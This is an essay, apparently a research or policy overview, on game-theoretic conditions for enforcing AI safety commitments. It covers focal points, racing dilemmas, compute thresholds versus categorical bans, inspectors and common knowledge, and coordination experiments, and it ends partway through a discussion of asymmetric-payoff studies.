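# What makes an AI safety commitment clear enough for others to coordinate on

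## Focal points and what a safety commitment has to do

An AI safety commitment is a public statement, legally binding or not, of what a party will or will not do in building or using advanced AI. Companies have made such commitments about the models they train and release, legislatures have written some into statute, and researchers have proposed others for treaties between states. Many of them work, if they work at all, because several parties hold back together. A government that fears falling behind a rival may observe a limit as long as the rival does too, and so may a company that fears losing its customers. These parties do not trust each other, and often no court or police force can make them comply. Whether they keep to a limit therefore depends a good deal on whether each party can tell when someone has broken it and expects the others to reach the same judgment.

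The theory of such lines is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It owes most to the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

### Pausing or racing

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each decide at the same time whether to pause work on a dangerous kind of system or race ahead with it. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second.

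| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by pausing if it expects B to pause (4 against 3) and by racing if it expects B to race (2 against 0). The same is true for B. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both to pause, and also for both to race, because in either case neither party gains by changing course alone. A game like this is called a coordination game, because it has more than one equilibrium and each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. This kind of coordination game is also called a "stag hunt" or "trust dilemma".

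Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause. Pausing earns A an average of 4*p*, and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing only when *p* is at least 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at 60 percent still races, because racing earns an expected 2.6 and pausing earns 2.4, even though it would prefer the joint pause and thinks the other side will probably pause.

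The parties may not end up at the better outcome. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) imagines two islands where pairs of people play a game every day, choosing to be friendly or aggressive. The game has the same 2/3 threshold. On the first island everyone expects friendliness and earns 50, while on the second everyone expects aggression and earns 20. The islanders are equally rational and face the same payoffs, but anyone on the second island who chooses to be friendly drops from 20 to 0. Some economists would rule out the bad equilibrium because everyone prefers the good one. Myerson objects that the theory could then no longer account for real cases of people stuck in a bad pattern. Two racing developers are in the same position as people on the second island, because whichever one pauses alone drops from 2 to 0.

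### Focal points and common knowledge

A focal point could raise each developer's estimate above two-thirds. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an outcome that parties converge on because each expects the others to expect it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is making the same guess, so they look for a place so obvious that each can be sure it is obvious to both. In informal experiments, Schelling found that people converge on the same choice far more often than they would by chance.

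Prominence helps to make an outcome focal, and so does uniqueness, since the couple cannot meet at the lost-and-found if the store has several. Fairness matters less. If one spouse is already standing next to the obvious meeting place, the other still has to do all the walking, because no other place would work. A focal point also doesn't need both parties' consent. Schelling imagines two people in a plane, one of whom remarks that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. The engine fails, they parachute out separately, and both go to the hill, even though one of them hates climbing. The remark works because it is the only proposal either has heard, and each knows that the other heard it.

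That last condition is the start of common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a class whose students have each learned that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, all of them know that all of them know. They have learned nothing new about the instructor, but they can now act on the fact together.

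The difference matters whenever acting alone leaves someone worse off. In a classic example, two generals can beat an enemy if both attack but will be routed if only one does. The first sends the second a message with the plan, but he cannot attack until he knows it arrived. The second cannot attack until he knows that the first knows, and no finite number of confirmations gives both the certainty they need. People get around this by relying on public events. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants videos in which, for example, two security guards saw a coffee spill either in plain view of each other or while hidden behind a bookshelf. They asked whether the guards could be said to have beliefs about each other's beliefs nested eighteen layers deep, and 89.5 percent agreed for the public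 version, compared with 17.5 percent for the private one.

The second figure should have been zero, so people sometimes assume a shared understanding that does not exist. A government could make that mistake about its own line. Participants in the study were individuals judging small everyday scenes, so the percentages probably don't apply to ministries or company boards. The study still supports the basic mechanism, as do earlier experiments that De Freitas and colleagues review. In an imagined stag hunt, participants chose to cooperate more often after a public smoke signal than after a string of one-way messages.

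### Why limits settle on differences of kind

Schelling applied focal points mainly to limited war, in which enemies fight but would both rather keep the fighting within bounds. They can seldom negotiate those bounds openly, so they need limits that each side can recognise unprompted. His best-known example is the limit on poison gas in the Second World War. Allowing some gas would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which a rule of "no gas" mostly avoids. A rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, might have been more even-handed, but neither side could count on the other to arrive at the same rule.

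Natural boundaries can also serve as focal points in war. Troops who fall back to a river can expect the enemy to expect a stand there. If they retreat past it, there may be no later place where the enemy would expect them to stop. Schelling saw the same pattern in haggling. A negotiator who comes down from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm, but one who comes down to 49 looks as if he will keep conceding. The only argument for a focal point may be the question "If not here, where?" The thirty-eighth parallel became a powerful focus for stalemate in Korea even though no physical feature marks it.

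Schelling pressed the argument hardest on nuclear weapons. By 1960 they came in a nearly continuous range of sizes, some small enough for ground troops to use, and some strategists considered a small one just another piece of artillery. Schelling agreed that physical effects gave little basis for distinguishing small nuclear weapons from conventional ones. But he saw the lack of a natural break in the scale as the problem with any size limit, because the line could be drawn anywhere and no one place had a better claim than another. A limit of "none at all" did stand out, and it was backed by a tradition of non-use that both sides recognised. He also thought that breaking this tradition once might destroy most of the inhibition against using nuclear weapons in later wars.

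A limit on a continuous quantity might fail even if every violation can be detected, because a small step past it seems minor and the other side has no obvious reason to treat it as the end of the agreement. Crossing a line that marks a difference in kind is dramatic, and both sides know that they may not find another stopping place. Game theorists have since formally derived a related result for norms enforced according to the type of act.

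Numbers can work as focal points. Schelling noticed that bargaining often ends on a round number. After trying many formulas, the countries funding UNRRA, the United Nations' relief agency of the 1940s, settled on 1 percent of gross national product, which he admits was also what the United States wanted. His evidence overall is a handful of historical cases and a small sample of people solving puzzles. He claimed only that it showed where to look for the terms of an agreement, and he did not estimate how likely the parties are to reach one.

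### What a focal point cannot do

A focal point selects among outcomes that could already sustain themselves, but it does not create a shared interest in restraint. Myerson notes in *Focal coordination and language in human evolution* that if a game has only one equilibrium, rational coordination must conform to it.

Suppose the payoff for racing alone in the pause-or-race example is 5 instead of 3. Racing is now better than pausing whether the other developer pauses (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), so a developer will race even if it is certain the other will pause. Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither will pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round of it, no line gives either developer a reason to stop, however clear and public the line is.

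Much therefore depends on whether a competitor does better by racing alone or by pausing together with its rivals, and people who write about AI disagree about this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the contest to build human-level AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, because even the winner risks war, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Their own example shows that fear of the technology is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States abstains. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build.

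A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates when the race becomes a stag hunt. Let *W* be the gain from winning, *D* the size of the loss if the system escapes control, and *q* the probability that it does. If the other side holds back, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and holding back is worth zero either way. The game becomes a stag hunt when building is worth less than zero, which happens when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 percent if *D* is nine times *W*, and 50 percent if they are equal. A reader replied that leaders might value victory enormously, since a superintelligent system could save them from dying of old age. The formula allows for a very large *W*, which would raise the threshold.

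*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of them ahead, in a race that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states think losing control would be harmful enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they think the harm would be small enough, both race. Between these extremes are two regions, one where the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up, and another where each will pause if it trusts the other to. Lack of clarity is the obstacle to a pause only in that last region. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium looks limited now but is growing as perceptions of the danger change.

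Focal points can matter in more games when those games are repeated. Suppose the developers play the prisoner's dilemma version again, with 5 for racing alone, but every year with no known end. Each follows the rule "pause as long as the other has always paused; after any breach, race forever". A developer that breaches gains 1 that year and loses 2 in every later year. If it values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, breaching brings no net gain once *d* reaches 1/3. But racing every year is also an equilibrium, so the game again has more than one self-sustaining outcome. Myerson stresses that the good outcome depends on a credible threat of switching to the bad one.

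Enforcement is therefore also a coordination problem. If party A thinks party B has broken the rule and B disagrees, B will see A's response as an unprovoked breach, and their joint pause can collapse even though both meant to keep it. When there are more parties, a government considering sanctions also wants to know whether others will join. The parties need a shared understanding of the trigger, which is the event or measurement that activates the promised response.

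A commitment can tell others what to expect, and it can also give the party making it more to lose by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman note that a party loses credibility if it breaks a public promise to cooperate, but they consider this a relatively weak deterrent. They put more weight on conditional promises ("I will if you will"), which in a trust dilemma would be enough to get the other side to cooperate, provided it believes them.

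### Five features of a usable line

Five features bear on whether a commitment can do this work.

*Discreteness* means that the rule depends on whether something was done, not on how much. For example, a glass of wine at a wedding clearly breaks a resolution to give up alcohol, but people can argue about whether it breaks a resolution to drink less.

A line is *salient* if it stands out from the alternatives, so that parties would pick it without being told. For example, two neighbours who have never discussed their boundary will both mow as far as the hedge.

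*Precision* means that the wording leaves little doubt about which acts break the rule. "Be home by eleven" is precise, unlike "don't be late". A rule can be precise without being discrete. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is exact, but driving at 51 is hardly different in kind from driving at 50.

*Verifiability* means that other parties can find out, in time to respond, whether someone has crossed the line. Flatmates can verify a rule against smoking in the kitchen because they can smell the smoke, but they would probably never learn who had broken a rule against reading their diaries.

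*Completeness* means that a party cannot reach the forbidden result without breaking the commitment. A parent's ban on phones at dinner is incomplete if the child can use a tablet instead.

### Compute thresholds and frontier safety policies

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model or its developer. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Above that line, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties, including testing the model for dangers and reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers chose computation partly because developers can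 estimate it before training starts, from the model's size and the amount of data, and partly because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. Some proposals for international agreements would use a threshold as a ceiling that nobody may exceed.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them; "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies within a year. A typical policy lists a few areas of danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes the level of ability in each that would call for stronger protection. It also describes what the company will do at that level. The company might guard the model's weights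 more closely (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy to run the model), restrict the model's release, or stop developing it further. The company usually decides whether a model has reached the level by testing it and judging what the results mean, and it can revise the policy.

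## Theory: why a ban on a kind of act is easier to enforce than a limit on an amount

Two governments can agree on a compute threshold and still disagree about whether a developer has passed it. Each may have its own estimate of the compute used in a training run, and neither sees the other's. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) argues that even a small uncertainty of this kind can make a limit on an amount fail if several parties have to enforce it together.

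Schelling objected to size limits because no point on a smooth scale stands out from its neighbours. A newer argument, from Hoffman and colleagues, applies even to a limit that everybody knows and has signed. Parties enforce a threshold norm once a continuous quantity passes a set number. They enforce a categorical norm according to the type of act, whatever its size. Categorical norms often track harm badly. For example, foreign governments may punish a ruler for using poison gas after doing little about far more deaths from ordinary weapons. Hoffman and colleagues asked why such norms are nonetheless so common.

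### Two witnesses and a line on a scale

Suppose France and the United States both want to punish any government that kills more than 1 percent of its own population. Each makes its own estimate of the deaths and then decides, without consulting the other, whether to impose sanctions. Neither wants to act alone. The table shows each country's payoffs.

| | Other witness sanctions | Other witness abstains |
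|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | *a* | *b* |
| **Abstains** | *c* | *d* |

Here *a* is larger than *c* and *d* is larger than *b*, so each witness does best by matching the other. If a witness thinks the other will sanction with probability *x*, sanctioning earns it *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*) on average and abstaining earns *cx* + *d*(1 − *x*). Sanctioning is the better choice when *x* is greater than

*p* = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

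This *p*, the critical belief, is how sure a witness must be that it won't be sanctioning alone before it will sanction. With the example payoffs *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 4, *p* is 4/6, or two-thirds. The pause-or-race game has the same critical belief, with pausing in place of sanctioning.

In the basic model, the number of deaths doesn't affect the payoffs, so a witness uses its estimate only to predict what the other witness will do. The true number is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range, and each estimate is off by a random amount, up to some maximum in either direction.

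### Why the line slips

Suppose both countries start out following the rule, and the American estimate is 1.001 percent. As far as the United States can tell, the French estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it puts the chance that the French estimate is also above the line at about 50 percent. Sanctioning would earn it an average of 2 (half of 4 plus half of 0), and abstaining would earn 3 (half of 2 plus half of 4). It therefore abstains, even though its own evidence points to a violation and it would prefer to sanction if France did too.

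France can work this out. If the United States will not act on an estimate just over 1 percent, the real line is a little higher, and France has the same doubt about an estimate just over that line. The line rises step by step until neither country sanctions at any level. With a critical belief below one-half, the line falls instead, because each country sanctions on estimates just under it, and both end up sanctioning regardless of the evidence. The line stays where the parties put it only if *p* is exactly one-half.

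The proof works for any error above zero, so better measurement makes each step smaller but does not stop the process. The parties don't need to be great reasoners either. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated a population in which strategies spread when they did well and a few members experimented at random. With *p* above one-half, the average threshold over 500 runs rose steadily until everyone had stopped sanctioning.

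Adding more witnesses doesn't help. With ten witnesses, a witness whose estimate falls exactly on the threshold thinks it equally likely that any number of the others, from zero to nine, will sanction, and the rule works only if the payoffs happen to balance. Letting witnesses choose how heavily to sanction doesn't help either, except in some special cases.

### When the evidence is yes or no

Now suppose the two countries punish any use of chemical weapons. Each sends surveyors, who either find residue or don't. In the worked example, a violation has occurred in 20 percent of cases, and each team is wrong 5 percent of the time.

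Out of 1,000 cases, 200 are real violations. A team detects 190 of those and raises a false alarm in 40 of the other 800, so it reports residue 230 times. The other team also finds residue in about 182 of those 230 cases, or 79 percent. A country whose team finds nothing puts the chance that the other team found residue at only 6 percent. Because each result is either yes or no, none leaves a country near 50 percent. The supplement to *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, by Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, gives the general condition. With these numbers, the norm can sustain itself for any critical belief between 0.06 and 0.79, a range that includes two-thirds.

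That margin depends on violations being fairly common. If they occur in 1 case out of 100 and the error rate stays at 5 percent, most reports of residue are false alarms. By the same formula, when one country finds residue, the chance that the other has found it too is only 19 percent. For that chance to reach a critical belief of two-thirds, the error rate would have to fall to about half a percent. Breaches of an AI treaty might well be rare, so a ban on a kind of act would still need a very low rate of false alarms, or some way for the parties to check an alarm together.

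### Between a category and a scale

Many quantities come in steps, and a quantity with only a few large steps behaves more like a category. Suppose harm has ten possible levels, the rule is to sanction from level 5 upward, and an estimate can be off by one level in either direction. A witness that sees a 5 knows that the true level is 4, 5 or 6, with equal probability. The chance that the other witness sees 5 or more is one-third if the true level is 4, two-thirds if it is 5, and 1 if it is 6, which averages to two-thirds. For a witness that sees a 4, the same calculation gives an average of one-third. The rule can therefore hold if *p* lies between 0.33 and 0.67.

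With twenty levels and an error of two, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6. With a hundred levels and an error of ten, it is roughly 0.48 to 0.52. The range depends on how many levels the error spans, so dividing a scale into coarse bands can help if the measurement is coarse.

Rounding off a fine measurement does not have the same effect. A witness with an estimate of 1.001 percent can record it as "above", but still knows how close the estimate was to the limit and still doubts that the other witness will act.

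### A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The model applies most directly to AI when two developers, A and B, are both watching a third, C. A and B will pause unless C trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, in which case they will race. Each privately estimates C's computation to within a factor of two, so if C uses exactly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, their estimates can fall anywhere from 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. On a scale that counts doublings, this is an error of up to one doubling either way. Suppose also that, before seeing any evidence, A and B consider every point on that scale equally likely.

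A's estimate is just under the limit. A should pause, but it sees only a 50 percent chance that B's estimate is also under the limit. At those odds, A expects a payoff of 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, so it races.

To be two-thirds sure that B will pause, A needs an estimate that is below the limit by 0.37 of a doubling, a factor of about 1.29, according to the formula in the supplement by Yoeli and colleagues. A therefore pauses only on estimates below 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If B expects this, its own cut-off falls to 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>, A's falls to 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in response, and after ten steps the cut-off is below 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If this reasoning continues indefinitely, no level of computation is low enough to sustain the pause. Estimates accurate to within 10 percent would shrink each step to about 3.5 percent, but the result would be the same.

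A and B face a similar pressure if there is no C and they are estimating each other's training runs. A knows its own total but not B's estimate of it. If A has trained right up to the limit, there is an even chance that B will think A has exceeded it and start racing, so A has reason to race first. To be two-thirds sure that B will judge it compliant, A would have to stay under about 7.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

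### When a number is good enough

Many numerical limits work, and Hoffman and colleagues identify several conditions under which they can. One is that the measurement has no error. If every party reads the same exact figure, nobody has to guess what the others saw when the figure is close to the limit. Outsiders' estimates of computation fall far short of this condition, but a tamper-proof count that all parties could read would meet it.

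A limit on an amount can also work when the enforcer's payoff doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The United States Environmental Protection Agency can sue a company over a pollution level without first guessing whether another agency will sue too. People choosing a business partner or a date can likewise apply whatever cut-off they like. A compute threshold in a statute therefore avoids the coordination problem if a single regulator enforces it, however arbitrary the number. The problem arises only for limits that rival companies or states have to enforce jointly, which includes most proposals for an international ceiling.

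Parties can also commit in advance to act when a limit is broken. A limit on an amount is harder to enforce because a party with a borderline estimate can still decide not to act. A law that automatically cut off chip exports once an estimate passed the limit would remove that choice, as long as the government couldn't easily suspend it.

The analysis is more complicated when payoffs do vary with the amount, as they usually do in global games, the branch of game theory from which Hoffman and colleagues borrowed their method. Suppose depositors are deciding whether to pull their money out of a shaky bank. Each gains more by withdrawing when the bank's assets are weaker, but the best choice also depends on what the others do. If they could all see the assets exactly, either a run or calm could sustain itself over a middle range of asset values. Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *Common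 Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria*, recount how Carlsson and van Damme, and later Morris and Shin, found that a small private error in what each person observes leaves only one possible outcome. In the bank example, a run then starts when the assets fall to one particular value.

Something similar happens in the sanctions model if punishing becomes more rewarding as the harm grows. The critical belief then falls as harm rises, and one threshold can remain, at the level of harm where *p* passes through one-half, but the parties cannot choose that level. If developers fear large training runs enough for the fear to change their payoffs, they may well react together at some amount of computation, though not necessarily the amount named in the treaty.

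### How an inspector makes a number behave like a category

The remaining exception is the most useful for AI agreements. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that France and the United States could enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they committed to reviewing all their estimates together at the United Nations. They also give the example of a large digital thermometer overlooking Harvard Square, which students could use to keep to a norm of wearing flip-flops only when it shows 95 degrees or more. An error of several degrees would not matter to the norm, because everybody sees the same display.

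An inspector could do the same for a compute limit. Suppose an inspector measures C's training run and publicly announces "over" or "not over", and A and B agree to go by that ruling. The inspector's measurement may be no better than theirs. But A expects B to race after "over" and pause after "not over", and in this game A does better by matching B. A therefore does best to follow the ruling even if its own estimate differs. The agreement can break if A and B rely on their own estimates and one of them is wrong, but it survives an error by the inspector because both act on the same ruling.

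Shared errors cause other problems. A false ruling that the limit was exceeded would end a pause that both developers wanted to keep, and a false ruling that it wasn't could let a dangerous system through. If either error happened too often, the developers would stop expecting each other to cooperate.

The inspector also has to reach a verdict. If A and B receive a technical report with no finding, each must interpret it alone and is again guessing at the other's judgment. A court plays the same role for vague rules as an inspector does for numerical ones. People may disagree about whether a precaution was "reasonable", but once a judge has ruled, they can all see whether it met the standard.

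### How much the parties must know about each other

A public ruling works because it comes close to creating common knowledge, and Dalkiran and colleagues work out how close it has to come. Their theorem covers any two-player game with the payoff structure above, and concerns when players can act differently in different circumstances, such as pausing normally and racing after a breach.

The theorem relies on a weakened form of common knowledge that Monderer and Samet introduced. An event is an "evident *p*-belief" if, whenever it happens, every player is at least *p* sure that it has happened. Dalkiran and colleagues prove that players can vary their behaviour if, and only if, there are two events that never occur together, one an evident *p*-belief and the other an evident (1 − *p*)-belief, where *p* is the critical belief. In the pause-or-race game, *p* is two-thirds. To pause at some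 times and race at others, the developers need one situation for pausing, in which each is at least two-thirds sure that they are both in it. They also need a separate situation for racing, in which each is at least one-third sure that they are both in it.

"The inspector has publicly cleared C" meets the two-thirds standard, but "Both of our estimates are under 10<sup>26</sup>" does not, because a developer whose estimate is right at the line is only 50 percent sure that it is true. The parties don't need certainty. If each has an independent 95 percent chance of hearing an announcement, and both hear it, its content meets the standard for any critical belief below 95 percent.

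Dalkiran and colleagues extend the theorem to larger groups, in which an action succeeds if a large enough share of members take it. They imagine a celebrated academic whose work has little substance, as nearly everyone in the field can see. Nobody wants to be the only one to snub him. If his colleagues have only private estimates of how many others have noticed, they may go on honouring him, even if those estimates are very accurate. If they all know exactly what share have noticed, and it is large enough, they can snub him together. Similarly, a public finding against an AI developer could prompt a response that widespread private suspicion had not.

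The theorem builds on Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), which turned the two generals problem into a precise game. Two players normally do best by both choosing one action, but sometimes circumstances change and both would gain by switching. Only one of them learns of the change. Their computers then exchange automatic confirmations, each with a small chance of getting lost, until one fails to arrive. As with the generals, no finite number of confirmations is enough, so the players keep to the usual action even after a long exchange.

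*Faulty Communication* shows that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. A series of bilateral talks about a suspected breach might therefore do less for joint enforcement than one meeting that everyone attends.

### Doubts about the model

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, cites several experiments in which many participants, unlike Rubinstein's players, coordinated after a limited number of messages, and argues that they were right to. In Rubinstein's model, two generals who had exchanged seventeen messages overnight would have to tell their queen that they still weren't ready to attack. Lederman traces this absurd result to the assumption that it is common knowledge that both players are rational. If they believe each other to be rational only to some finite depth,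 however great, the proof fails, and it can be rational to attack after a few messages.

The same objection weakens the argument against thresholds. Developers who reason only three steps ahead would let the limit fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and stop there, so some limit would survive, although not the one they wrote down. The first step is harder to avoid, because it requires only that A expects B to follow the rule and notices how uncertain B's estimate is.

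In Hoffman and colleagues' simulations, players reached the same collapse through trial and error, without any deep reasoning, but those populations had many rounds to learn. Governments enforcing an AI treaty might face two or three borderline cases in a decade, so the line might not have time to slip far.

Categorical norms may also be common for a simpler reason, that people find categories easier to notice, remember and talk about. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays a part but doubt that it explains cases with high stakes and plenty of deliberation, such as the American debate over punishing Syria's use of chemical weapons. Their model also predicts that people will rely on categories more when punishment has to be collective than when each person acts alone, which the simpler explanation does not predict. The group later tested its ideas in surveys and in games played for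 money.

A more practical difficulty is that a ban on a kind of act does not guarantee yes-or-no evidence. A laboratory test for chemical residue usually gives a clear answer. A ban on training new models is just as categorical, but an outsider watching a data centre might be 40 or 60 percent sure that training is under way. If much of the evidence is this uncertain, each enforcer again has to guess how the others will read it. Joint enforcement therefore depends less on whether the rule names a category than on whether the evidence available to the enforcers clearly indicates violation or compliance.

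### What enforcers need from a rule

An inspector or court solves the problem only if the parties are willing to act on its rulings, and some of them may think the rule draws the line in the wrong place. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) studies this with a model of two buyers and a seller in a world without police. The buyers pay in advance. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering badly, and a buyer's only way to punish this is to stop buying for one period.

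Suppose the price is 10, a proper delivery costs the seller 5, and the seller values next period's profit at 90 percent of this period's. Cheating saves the seller 5 now. Losing one buyer for a period costs the seller 4.5, and losing both costs 9, so only a boycott by both buyers deters cheating. Each buyer therefore needs to know whether the other will treat a given delivery as a breach, but their private ideas of what counts as one differ.

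Two buyers can coordinate a boycott of a seller if an institution classifies the seller's conduct as "wrongful" or "not wrongful" and both follow its classification. But boycotting costs a buyer money, including when the other buyer was the victim. A buyer will join only if the institution's idea of a breach matches its own often enough for the future protection to be worth the price. Hadfield and Weingast stress in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) that this makes enforcement more than a pure coordination problem, because a focal point that ignores the interests of a necessary enforcer will not hold.

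From this set-up they derive a list of features that legal philosophers had mostly defended on other grounds:

- The classifications must be public, so that each enforcer can look them up and knows that the others can too.
- There must be one answer to each case. The rules may be complicated, but somebody must have recognised authority to settle doubts, as a court does or as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland.
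- The rules must be stable for longer than the seller would need. A seller only has to know today's rule, but a buyer who pays for a boycott today gets the benefit years later.
- The rules must be general enough to protect everyone whose help is essential. If two wealthy buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the rules can ignore a poor third one.
- Whoever applies the rules must be neutral, since otherwise enforcers can't predict its future rulings from its past ones.
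- The process must be open, so that a party with an unforeseen problem can argue that the rules cover it.

An AI developer that judges its own compliance is not neutral, so its verdict gives rivals little evidence of how others will respond. An international limit on AI that addressed only one country's fears would give other countries little reason to help enforce it. The rule may also have to satisfy states that make advanced chips, because sanctions might fail without their help, but it could leave out the concerns of states without such leverage.

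Hadfield and Weingast think, but do not prove, that joint enforcement could survive some ambiguity. They expect it to tolerate fairly little, because a failed boycott is harder to interpret when the rule is vague. If the rule is clear and one buyer doesn't join, the other can infer that its partner no longer finds the rule worth supporting. If the rule is vague, the partner may simply have read the case differently. It might take several failed boycotts to tell which, and each one costs money and leaves the seller unpunished.

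Their model does not explain how the parties settle on an institution. One buyer has to boycott alone for a period and announce which set of rules it is following, before it knows whether the other will join. Because it takes on more of the cost, the first buyer needs more favorable rules than the second does. Rival states choosing an AI inspector would face the same problem, and each might prefer one more sympathetic to its own developers. If they ended up with two inspectors who reached different verdicts on the same training run, each state would again have to guess which verdict the other meant to follow.

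## Experiments on salience, uncertain thresholds and vague wording

Experimental economists have studied small versions of the problem that rival states would face in choosing an AI inspector. In these games, two strangers win money if they make the same choice without talking beforehand. In some versions, each prefers a different choice. The results show which changes to a game make coordination easier or harder, but we can't use them to estimate how often governments would succeed, because the players are mostly students and the prizes are small.

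### Picking and matching

Schelling tried his puzzles on about forty people, a sample he called unscientific. In one, two people win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails, so two chosen at random would have matched about 75 percent of the time. When he asked for any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. When he asked where they would go to meet somebody in New York City if they hadn't agreed on a place, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon as the time.

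Schelling found his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut, and suspected that this influenced their answer. People from elsewhere might have converged on another landmark, or on none. Governments could likewise fail to converge on a limit on AI that seems obvious to only one of them.

People might give the same answer just because similar people have similar first thoughts. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this by asking two groups the same questions. The first group could answer however they liked, while the second tried to match an unknown partner's answer. When asked for any day of the year, about 6 percent of the first group wrote Christmas Day, compared with 44 percent of the second. When asked for a number, the first group most often chose 7 and the second most often chose 1.

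The matchers therefore looked for an answer that would stand out to someone else who was also trying to match, rather than just writing down whatever came to mind. Similarly, a developer proposing a limit on AI has to ask which limit its rivals would expect everyone to notice, which may not be the one its own engineers think of first.

### Small disagreements

Schelling also tried games in which the players wanted to match but preferred different outcomes. If both chose heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, even though matching on tails paid them more. Two players drawn at random from these groups would have matched only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips, though Schelling counted the result as a success.

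Later experiments found an even weaker effect. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of players choose between the labels X and Y. When a match paid each player $5, 76 percent chose X, which gives a 64 percent chance that two random players match. In another version, matching on X paid the first player $5 and the second $6, and matching on Y paid the reverse. Only 33 percent of first players chose X, compared with 61 percent of second players, and the chance of a match fell to 46 percent. Players also often failed to match when their payoffs differed by only ten cents.

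Some of these games were hypothetical. People given the instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* had to imagine playing a game about Chicago skyscrapers with a University of Chicago student. Players with more to lose might concentrate harder on finding the obvious answer. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested that idea with 288 students in Norwich. Each student received two slips of paper, marked A and B, and sealed one in an envelope. The table shows the chance that two randomly chosen players would match.

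| Payoffs for matching | Both players get the same | One player gets a fifth more |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 (or £0.50 and £0.60) | 75% | 50% |
| £5 (or £5 and £6) | 72% | 50% |
| £15 (or £15 and £18) | 96% | 50% |

The highest stakes led nearly everyone to choose A when the payoffs were equal. With unequal payoffs, multiplying the stakes by thirty made no difference, and the players did no better than if they had flipped coins.

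This counts against the hope that states will find an obvious limit on AI simply because so much depends on it. But the experiment did not separate the size of the shared gain from the size of the conflict. Parravano and Poulsen scaled every payoff by the same factor, so the gap between the two players' prizes grew from 10 pence to £3. They leave open what would happen if a match were worth £15 to one player and £16 to the other. An agreement that prevents a catastrophe might be closer to that case, with a very large shared gain and a modest dispute over terms.

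### Why the obvious answer stops working

van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, found a way to see what players were thinking. They put 142 students at two German universities into teams of two, and each team tried to match the choice of another team. Each student first wrote to a teammate, suggesting a choice and explaining it. The computer later picked one teammate's final decision at random, so a persuasive message was a student's only way to influence the other's decision.

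When payoffs were equal, students often wrote about what both teams ought to do. One recommended a slice of a pie diagram because its unusual colour would attract attention and give the teams a way to coordinate. When payoffs were unequal, most messages were about who would get more and hardly mentioned the labels.

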